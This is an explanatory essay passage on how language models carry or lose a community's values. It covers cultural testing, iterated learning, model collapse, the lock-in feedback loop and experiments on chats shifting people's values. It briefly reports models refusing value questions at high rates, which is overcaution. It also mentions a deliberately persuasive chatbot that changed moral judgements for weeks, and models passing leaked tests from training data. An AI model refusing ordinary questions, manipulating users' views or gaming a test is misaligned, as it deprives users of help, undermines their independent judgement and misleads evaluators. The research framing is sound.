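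Telling GPT-5.4 the user's country narrowed the gap only from 0.343 to 0.336, while asking it for a prediction narrowed the gap to 0.270. The model therefore contained more information about Jordanians or Kenyans than it used when one of them was asking. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 showed the same pattern, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved by a similarly small amount either way.

A model asked for a prediction has to describe the country, but a model asked for advice falls back on its defaults from post-training, and nothing requires it to consider the user's customs first. Didenko and colleagues cite a test of 14 models in which scores on a values questionnaire had almost no correlation (0.04) with the models' choices in written situations.

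Wedgwood and colleagues don't assume that a model *should* adapt to the user's country. A Jordanian may be asking because she disagrees with her neighbours. In the case of wages, a fair answer might mention the relatives' claim and ask what the worker thinks of it, since a model that leaves the claim out gives the worker no chance to accept or reject it.

### A test of the wage rule

To test a model, the fishing community could ask it three questions: what people there expect someone to do with a first wage, what a worker from the community should do with it, and what a worker should do with it when the question doesn't mention the community. Asking each question in five wordings and two languages, with 20 runs of each combination, would give 200 answers per question. The results might look like this.

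| Question | Answers that mention relatives' claims |
|---|---|
| What do people there expect? | 190 of 200 |
| What should a worker from there do? | 84 of 200 |
| What should a worker do? | 6 of 200 |

The model's 95% success rate on the top question shows that it has learned the custom. But it applies the custom less than half the time when told where the worker lives, and almost never mentions it by default. A test with only the top question would have missed these failures. The next table shows what each part of such a test can detect.

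| Part of the test | What failure looks like in the data |
|---|---|
| Repeat every question | One model's answers vary as much as answers from different models |
| Change the wording, the tone and the order of any options | The advice flips although the meaning hasn't changed |
| Ask in the local language and in English | Most of the 84 answers that mention relatives are in one language |
| Report refusals for each question | The blanks cluster on subjects such as religion, sex or politics |
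| Use open-ended cases, including tasks | The model explains the custom, then sets up a bank account that ignores it |
| Have people from the community judge the answers | Judges accept the facts but say the advice would shame the worker, or the young reject what elders approve |

Refusals need careful handling because dropping the refused questions can remove those on which societies differ. In Wightman and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 4.7 refused or gave an unusable answer 21% of the time, compared with 1% for DeepSeek V4. To compare all ten models fairly, the team left out eight questions, mostly on controversial topics or particular institutions. Rewording a question to avoid refusals is also risky. When Nguyen and Ahmad softened a question about God for this reason, its typical noise ratio was 1.45, compared with 0.95 for the survey's own wording.

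Judges should score the answers without knowing which model wrote them, and the report should show where the judges disagree. Test builders often filter out disagreement instead. CulturalBench, the test of local customs, accepted a question only if at least four of five annotators agreed on it. This rule is sensible for facts about food or holidays, but it would throw out every question on which the two sisters differ.

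### Peoples no survey has reached

Researchers can't use the map to compare a model's values with those of a community that has no position on it. Tao and colleagues had to leave out Egypt, Kuwait, Qatar, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan because each lacked valid answers to at least one of the ten questions. Daryani and colleagues kept countries with some missing answers, since the gaps are concentrated on sensitive questions in authoritarian, religious and post-conflict societies. Requiring complete data would exclude many of the places where it is most important to check how a model represents people's values.

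National surveys include very few members of small peoples, even in countries where the surveys are complete. A group that makes up half a percent of the population would supply seven or eight people to a national sample of 1,500. Comparing a model's answers with those of the average Namibian or Motswana is therefore almost useless for judging whether it understands the Ju/'hoan rule about meat. Asking the model to estimate the missing answers would only compare it with its own estimates.

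Such a community can still run the test of the wage rule, because that test needs judges rather than a survey. It could also put the worker's case to its own members to learn how common each view is. With 60 people chosen at random, a result of 50% would be accurate to within about 13 percentage points, which is enough to distinguish a near-universal rule from a disputed one. The community may want to keep the questions and answers private, because once they are online, a later model can learn them from its training data and pass the test without giving better advice.

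## Checking what is lost from one generation of models to the next

Suppose the fishing community repeats its test on every new version of a model. When the question doesn't mention the community, relatives' claims on a first wage come up in 6 of 200 answers from one version, 5 from the next and 4 from the one after. Chance could easily explain each change, so someone comparing only neighbouring versions would see little reason to worry. But if each version trains partly on text that earlier versions wrote, the decline may be real and may continue.

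### Learning from the last learner

In *iterated learning*, each learner learns from someone who learned in the same way. Researchers first used these chains of learners to study how languages change as children learn them from their parents. The chains also show how a value can change even when nobody argues against it.

Suppose a community follows one of two rules about a first wage, "give first" or "save first". Under the giving rule, 80% of the stories people tell are about someone who gave. Under the saving rule, 20% are. Each learner hears one story, works out which rule is likelier, adopts a rule with those odds and tells one story to the next learner. Before hearing anything, every learner thinks there is only a 20% chance that the rule is to give. After a story about giving, the chance becomes

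(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.5

After a story about saving, it is about 0.06. If the first storyteller certainly follows the giving rule, the chance that each later learner follows it is:

| Learner | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th and later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of following "give first" | 41% | 26% | 21% | About 20% |

The chain has returned to the learners' starting assumption, and it would have ended there even if the first storyteller had believed in saving. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) traces the general result to a 2007 proof by Griffiths and Kalish. In a related experiment, people passed on a relationship between two quantities. Within four generations they settled on a straight rising line, whatever relationship the chain had started with.

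A chain of learners drifts more slowly when each learner gets more examples. According to *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (2016), the chain can preserve what it started with indefinitely if each learner gets slightly more examples than the one before.

The proof assumes learners who weigh evidence perfectly, which language models don't do. But similar drift appears in other kinds of learner. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) describes a simulation with 300 generations of small neural networks, in which words like "all" and "most" often evolved towards a logical pattern that single networks only slightly preferred.

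Guo and colleagues tested two language models with seven billion weights each. In each of ten generations, they trained a fresh copy of the original model on 50,000 passages that the previous generation had written. In English, the only language they measured, rare constructions disappeared before common ones, and constructions that depend on social context disappeared before purely grammatical ones. If that order holds more widely, a later model could still write grammatical sentences after losing the indirect phrasing people use to refuse a request from an uncle.

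A model's starting assumptions come from its design and earlier training, so nobody can observe them directly. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) describes how researchers can infer them by repeatedly feeding a model's answers back to it and seeing where the answers settle. Before any company trains on a model's text, an auditor could use this method to find out which rule about wages the model would drift towards.

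### Missing by chance and missing by habit

Views can drop out of a corpus in two quite different ways.

Suppose 1 document in 1,000 expresses the widow's view that she owes nothing to in-laws who never helped her. A developer draws 1,000 documents at random to train the next model. The probability that none of them contains her view is

(1 − 1/1,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.37

If a view is missing from a sample, a model trained only on that sample has no example of it to pass on. *RAG Collapse* (2026) compares this to rolling a die ten times, never getting a 2, and then reweighting the die to match the rolls, so that it can never land on 2.

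Now suppose no view goes missing by chance, but each model writes about the widow's view only 80% as often as the text it trained on. After ten generations, its share is

0.8^10 ≈ 0.11

or 11% of what it was.

The second kind of loss matters more for very large corpora. If a developer draws a million documents instead of a thousand, about a thousand of them will express the widow's view, and the chance of missing it entirely is effectively zero. But a model that underuses the view by a fifth will do so however many documents it trains on. Very rare views can still be lost by chance. If a view appears on only twelve pages in the whole corpus and a filter keeps a random tenth of all pages, there is a 28% chance that all twelve will be removed.

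In *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, Le (2026) used experiments to separate the two kinds of loss. Le trained very simple models on *On the Origin of Species* and *Moby-Dick* to predict each word from the two before it, then trained each new model on the previous one's output. After twelve generations, only about a fifth of the original rare words remained in the training text. The losses were within three percentage points of what chance alone would produce.

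A small neural network that wrote letter by letter did much worse. It misspelled most rare words in the first generation, and only 4% were left after six, mainly because of bad copying. A third model, which restarted from the same pretrained weights each generation, kept 59% of its rare words after ten generations, compared with the 33% expected from chance alone. The pretrained weights probably resupplied words that the training text had lost.

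Filters can make the losses much larger. In Le's simple models, a filter that selected text resembling a separate sample of the same book left 1% to 2% of the rare words, while keeping half the text at random left about 20%. Words are easier to count than values, but the same filters could also remove views that few people express. *Position* (2026), a paper about communities with little text online, argues that the risk extends to words people coin to change how others see a group, because these words start out rare.

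### Model collapse and the replies

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) made this problem widely known in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They repeatedly trained language models on the models' own output and observed what they called *model collapse*, in which the output became less varied and eventually stopped resembling the original text.

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) argued that this result depends on discarding the old data. When researchers kept the human data and added each model's output to it, the error levelled off instead of growing. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), however, used a simplified mathematical model and found that some harm remains unless the share of synthetic data shrinks towards zero, and that the harm can be greater in bigger models.

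Both papers can be right, because an error can stop growing and still be larger than it would have been without synthetic data. *Position* (2025), a paper on what researchers mean by collapse, notes that when new data are added to old data, the error stays bounded even though the human share falls towards zero. Developers usually keep old human text, so runaway collapse is unlikely in the largest models.

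A rare view can still become rarer when average error is stable. The table continues the example in which each model writes about the widow's view 80% as often as its training text does.

| What each new model trains on | Share of the view in the training text after ten generations, compared with the start |
|---|---|
| Only the last model's text | 11% |
| 10% new human text, 90% the last model's text | 38% |
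| 30% new human text, 70% the last model's text | 68% |
| All earlier text, plus an equal-sized batch from each new model | 66% |

With new human text, the share stops falling. At 10%, it settles at

0.1 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.8) ≈ 0.36

of its original level. If developers only keep the old text, the share falls very slowly but never quite stops. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) likewise finds that newly collected human data prevents collapse once it has enough weight in training. The table assumes that people go on expressing the widow's view as often as before. If they learn what to think about wages partly from a model, the new human text will contain the view less often too.

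### When users and a model learn from each other

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, modelled this loop between people and an AI system. One AI adviser and *N* − 1 people all try to estimate an unknown number. At every step, each of them gets a new measurement with some random error. People also see the adviser's current belief, and the adviser sees theirs, but people don't talk to each other. Each combines the evidence as follows:

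new *q*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ + Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*q*ⱼ

new *b*ᵢ = (*p*ᵢ*m*ᵢ + Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*q*ⱼ*b*ⱼ) / new *q*ᵢ

- *m*ᵢ is the average of *i*'s own measurements, and *p*ᵢ is the confidence they justify.
- *b*ᵢ is *i*'s combined belief, and *q*ᵢ is *i*'s confidence in it.
- *w*ᵢⱼ is how far *i* trusts *j*. It is *λ*₁ when the adviser listens to a person, *λ*₂ when a person listens to the adviser, and 0 between people.

A person who treats the adviser as an independent source counts their own belief twice, because the adviser's belief already includes it. The adviser then learns from the person's increased confidence and passes it on to everyone.

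Each time confidence passes from the adviser to the people and back, it is multiplied by (*N* − 1)*λ*₁*λ*₂. If this number is 1 or less, new measurements eventually bring everyone to the true value, although at exactly 1 people become overconfident on the way. If it is greater than 1, the group settles on a false value and becomes increasingly certain of it.

With 100 people, *λ*₁ = 0.1 and *λ*₂ = 0.11, the product of these three numbers is 1.1. After 100 round trips, the recycled confidence has grown nearly 14,000-fold, while confidence from real measurements has grown only in proportion to time. Random errors in the first few measurements therefore determine the final belief. The theorem as printed refers to each person's private average, which always approaches the truth, but the proof is about the combined belief, and the result makes sense only for the combined belief.

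Whether a model with a billion users easily exceeds the threshold depends on how it learns from them. If the adviser averages people's views instead of adding up their confidence, *λ*₁ is 1/(*N* − 1) and the product is *λ*₂, so people would have to trust the adviser more than themselves to exceed the threshold. Qiu and colleagues also point out that people tend to give each voice less weight as a group grows.

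### A hundred simulated people and a year of real chats

Qiu and colleagues then simulated the loop in ordinary language. They had GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, play 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. The four topics included whether population decline is good for the young. The same model played an authority that had access to the group's opinions, and the simulated people consulted it and updated their views over many rounds. Opinions on all four topics gathered near one end of the scale or the other. For example, opinions about whether Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg should have retired earlier started out divided and were tightly bunched after 200 rounds.

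The instructions probably produced some of this. They told the simulated people that the authority had expertise, assigned them a level of trust in it, and forbade them to answer that an issue was complex. The authority had to choose from beliefs the group already held, and no new evidence came from outside. The simulation shows that the loop can narrow opinion under these conditions, but not how often real people behave this way.

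For evidence from real users, the team turned to WildChat, a set of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over about a year. Software extracted the concepts mentioned and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on nearby branches. For a tree of *T* concepts, the diversity score is

*D* = 1 − log(average of *T*/*S*) / log *T*

where *S* is the size of the smallest branch that contains both of two randomly chosen concepts. If the tree has 10,000 concepts and random pairs always share a branch of 100, *D* is 0.5. Unrelated concepts give a score near 1. The main analysis covered the 2.5% of concepts most closely tied to morality, politics or religion, and only what users wrote.

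| Test | Result for value-laden concepts |
|---|---|
| Trend over time among GPT-4 users | Diversity fell |
| Trend over time among GPT-3.5 Turbo users | Diversity rose |
| Change in the trend when a new model version arrived | Downward at all three switches |
| Heavy users, allowing for differences between them | Lower after switches, but possibly by chance (*p* = 0.07) |

The sudden changes at the version switches are the best evidence, since most other influences change gradually. But results for one of the switches varied with the measure of diversity. The heavy-user analysis found declines on all six measures, but only two were statistically significant. People may also use a new version for different tasks, and they can bring up fewer subjects without changing their beliefs. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and want randomised experiments. The WildChat data give reason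 to look for a feedback loop, but they don't show that users' values have become locked in.

### Can a group lock in a false value?

The theorem is about a quantity with a true value, like the weight of a stone. Moral questions may not have correct answers. If there is no correct answer to what a worker owes her cousins, a group can't settle on a false one, and it is unclear what would count as measuring one. People who think there are moral truths can apply the theorem more directly, but they still have to explain how each person gets independent evidence of those truths.

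The model also has one right answer for everybody, so every disagreement in it is an error. But the two sisters on the cannery bus may disagree because one has children to feed and the other doesn't. Below the threshold, people in the model also converge, but on the truth. A loss of diversity is therefore not enough to distinguish lock-in from learning, since a community also becomes less diverse when it stops defending wife-beating.

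However, the double counting doesn't depend on moral truth. A young worker may read in a model's answer that most people put savings first, and take this as independent support for a view the model learned from people like her. She would then overestimate how much support the view has.

The theorem also applies fairly directly to beliefs about what other people value, because those beliefs can be true or false. If a model keeps telling villagers that everyone at the 2026 meeting agreed, and later learns from what they repeat, the villagers could become certain of something false about their neighbours. Someone who shares the four elders' objection might then keep quiet about it.

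In a moral lock-in, a group would hold a value that new arguments and experiences could no longer change. To detect this, researchers would have to give people a good argument or a new fact and see whether anyone changed their mind. Neither the simulation nor the WildChat analysis tested that.

### How far a conversation moves someone

A recent experiment suggests that people's priorities move during a conversation with a model but soon move back. For *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), Rahman, Sadek and Desai asked 200 American adults to advise people facing real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in a city their partner didn't want to live in. Everyone completed three rounds, each with a new dilemma and a questionnaire about values. In the second round, three-quarters of them first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions not to recommend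 anything. The rest read a fixed AI-written list of considerations.

Compared with those readers, people who had chatted with a model favored personal goals over social ones by 0.31 to 0.43 points more on a six-point scale. This was mostly because they rated success and power as more important, while their concern for others hardly fell. All three companies' models had a similar effect. By the next task, which involved no AI, the differences were close to zero.

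People's values moved in a common direction, but their rankings of values didn't detectably become more alike. In the last round, people who had chatted varied less than the comparison group in how strongly they ranked some values above others, partly because the comparison group had become more varied. The chats also took longer than reading the list, so extra time spent thinking may explain some of the shift in values.

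A temporary shift can still matter if it comes just before a lasting decision, such as moving away from an aunt who needs help. The experiment didn't involve people making decisions about their own lives, or test what happens after hundreds of conversations. Rahman and colleagues cite another experiment in which five-minute chats with a deliberately persuasive chatbot changed moral judgements for two weeks, while neutral chats had no effect.

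### Shared and personal assistants

Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, analysed what repeated use might do to writing style. In their model, each writer has a preferred style and moves towards a mixture of that style and the assistant's. Let *c* be the assistant's weight in the mixture, the same for everyone. With a shared assistant, the gap between any two writers shrinks to 1 − *c* times the gap between their preferred styles. With personal assistants, it shrinks to

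(1 − *c*) / (1 − *ρc*)

where *ρ* is the share of each assistant's new training that comes from its own user. The table uses *c* = 0.8.

| Assistant | Remaining gap between two writers |
|---|---|
| Shared, never retrained | 20% |
| Shared, retrained on everyone's writing | 20% |
| Personal, half of new training from its own user | 33% |
| Personal, all new training from its own user | 100% |

Retraining a shared assistant changes the style that writers are drawn towards, but it doesn't bring them any closer together than a fixed assistant would. Variety disappears only when everyone follows the assistant completely. A community might still care about the change in style, because retraining bases the common style on what users write instead of the developer's initial choices.

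Thejaswi and colleagues also show why people might conform more than is good for the group. A writer who sounds like everyone else gains clarity but makes it harder for others to find a different voice, and has no reason to consider that effect.

The model is about style, and the researchers didn't fit its simulations to data. It also treats each person's preferred style as permanent, which is doubtful for values. A child who grows up reading an assistant's advice may never form the preference that would have pulled her away from it. Another drawback of personal assistants, Qiu and colleagues argue, is that they replace one large echo chamber with many small ones. People could still differ from one another while each hears only agreement.

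### What would count as detecting a loss

A model can become more biased while its general test scores stay almost the same. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) repeatedly trained a small model on professional biographies that the model had written. In one version of the experiment, its score on a broad knowledge test barely moved after one round (from 42.1 to 42.0), but a measure of social bias rose from 0.51 to 0.65. After five rounds, bias had doubled and the knowledge score had fallen to 32.1. The model also seemed to get better at predicting its training text throughout, but the paper measured this on each round's own machine-written text, which was probably easier to predict.

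To detect the loss of a value, a tester therefore needs to look for that value, using the same materials every time.

1. *Keep a fixed set of human answers.* Ask people from the community to respond to a set of cases, record the date, and keep the set private.
2. *Track rare views by name.* List "owes nothing to in-laws who never helped" and "gives only for school fees and funerals" separately. A single variety score could stay level while one view replaced another.
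3. *Give every version the same questions*, with the same settings and the same mixture of wordings and languages. Save the full answers, because companies withdraw old models. If the graders change, have the new ones regrade some old answers.
4. *Ask people again every few years.* A fixed set shows whether the model has changed, but not whether the community has.

A gradual loss is much easier to detect by comparing distant versions of a model than consecutive ones. Suppose a view appears in 5% of answers, and each new version expresses it 80% as often as the one before. A tester would need about 6,700 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the first drop, from 5% to 4%, at the usual 5% significance level. After five new versions the share would be 1.6%, and about 440 answers each from the first and last versions would be enough. These figures assume independent answers,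 so a test that reuses a few question wordings would need more.

The new survey of people then helps to explain the result.

| The view in the model's answers | The view among people | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Steady | The model is losing it |
| Falls | Falls | The model is following people, or influencing them |
| Steady | Falls | The model is out of date |
| Falls in ordinary advice, steady when asked about directly | Steady | The view is still usable but less of a default |

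If a view appears less and less in models' answers across several versions and question wordings, while people still hold it, that would be good evidence of loss. It wouldn't show that machine-written text was the cause, since a new filter or a change in post-training could have the same effect. To show the cause, developers would need to compare paired models trained with and without machine-written text over several generations. Nobody seems to have published such a test for a named moral view in a large commercial model. In the available comparison of released models, Wright and colleagues found that newer ones generally made more varied claims, so narrowing isn't inevitable.

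### What keeps rare views in circulation

New human writing is the most reliable protection in these experiments, but people may write less from their own experience if they can ask a model instead. Le models this choice with an idea from the study of cultural evolution. Copying takes less effort than finding out for oneself, so more people copy until copying is no better on balance. Some people must keep learning directly, despite the effort, or the copies become outdated. With the wage rule, those people are the ones who attend the meeting, argue with an uncle and report what happened. An archive that pays young people to record such arguments also funds some of the new writing that future models need.

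Disagreement helps if people can tell where a view came from. In Qiu and colleagues' model, conversation between people would strengthen the loop if they treated every repeated opinion as new evidence. Lower trust in the adviser would weaken it. Halving *λ*₂ in the earlier example cuts the product from 1.1 to 0.55, well below the threshold. A model that names the four elders and dates their objection makes double counting less likely, because villagers can recognise the same four people when they hear the story again. Fact-checking and sources that don't depend on users' opinions also work against lock-in, though Qiu and colleagues don't know how strong these are compared with the loop.

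Competing models may help too. In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (December 2025), Hodel and West divided a fixed set of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model. After each round of training, they pooled and shuffled the copies' output, then divided it among the copies as training text for the next round. A single model was best at predicting human-written text for the first few rounds, but then deteriorated quickly. Over ten rounds, four models did best on average. Sixteen started badly, because each had little to learn from, but improved over time. The advantage of variety was greater with larger models, and it remained when the researchers replaced 10% of the machine-written text with original text in each round.

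The experiment measured how well models predicted Wikipedia text, so it is only indirect evidence about values. Its models differed because they had learned from different text, whereas leading commercial models train on much of the same web and often give similar answers. Having more companies won't add much variety if they all collect the same pages. Hodel and West suggest that governments monitor how similar models are and subsidise ones that use less common data or serve minority communities. A community-run model like Te Hiku's could qualify, but its output would add to the variety of later models only if the community let others train on it.
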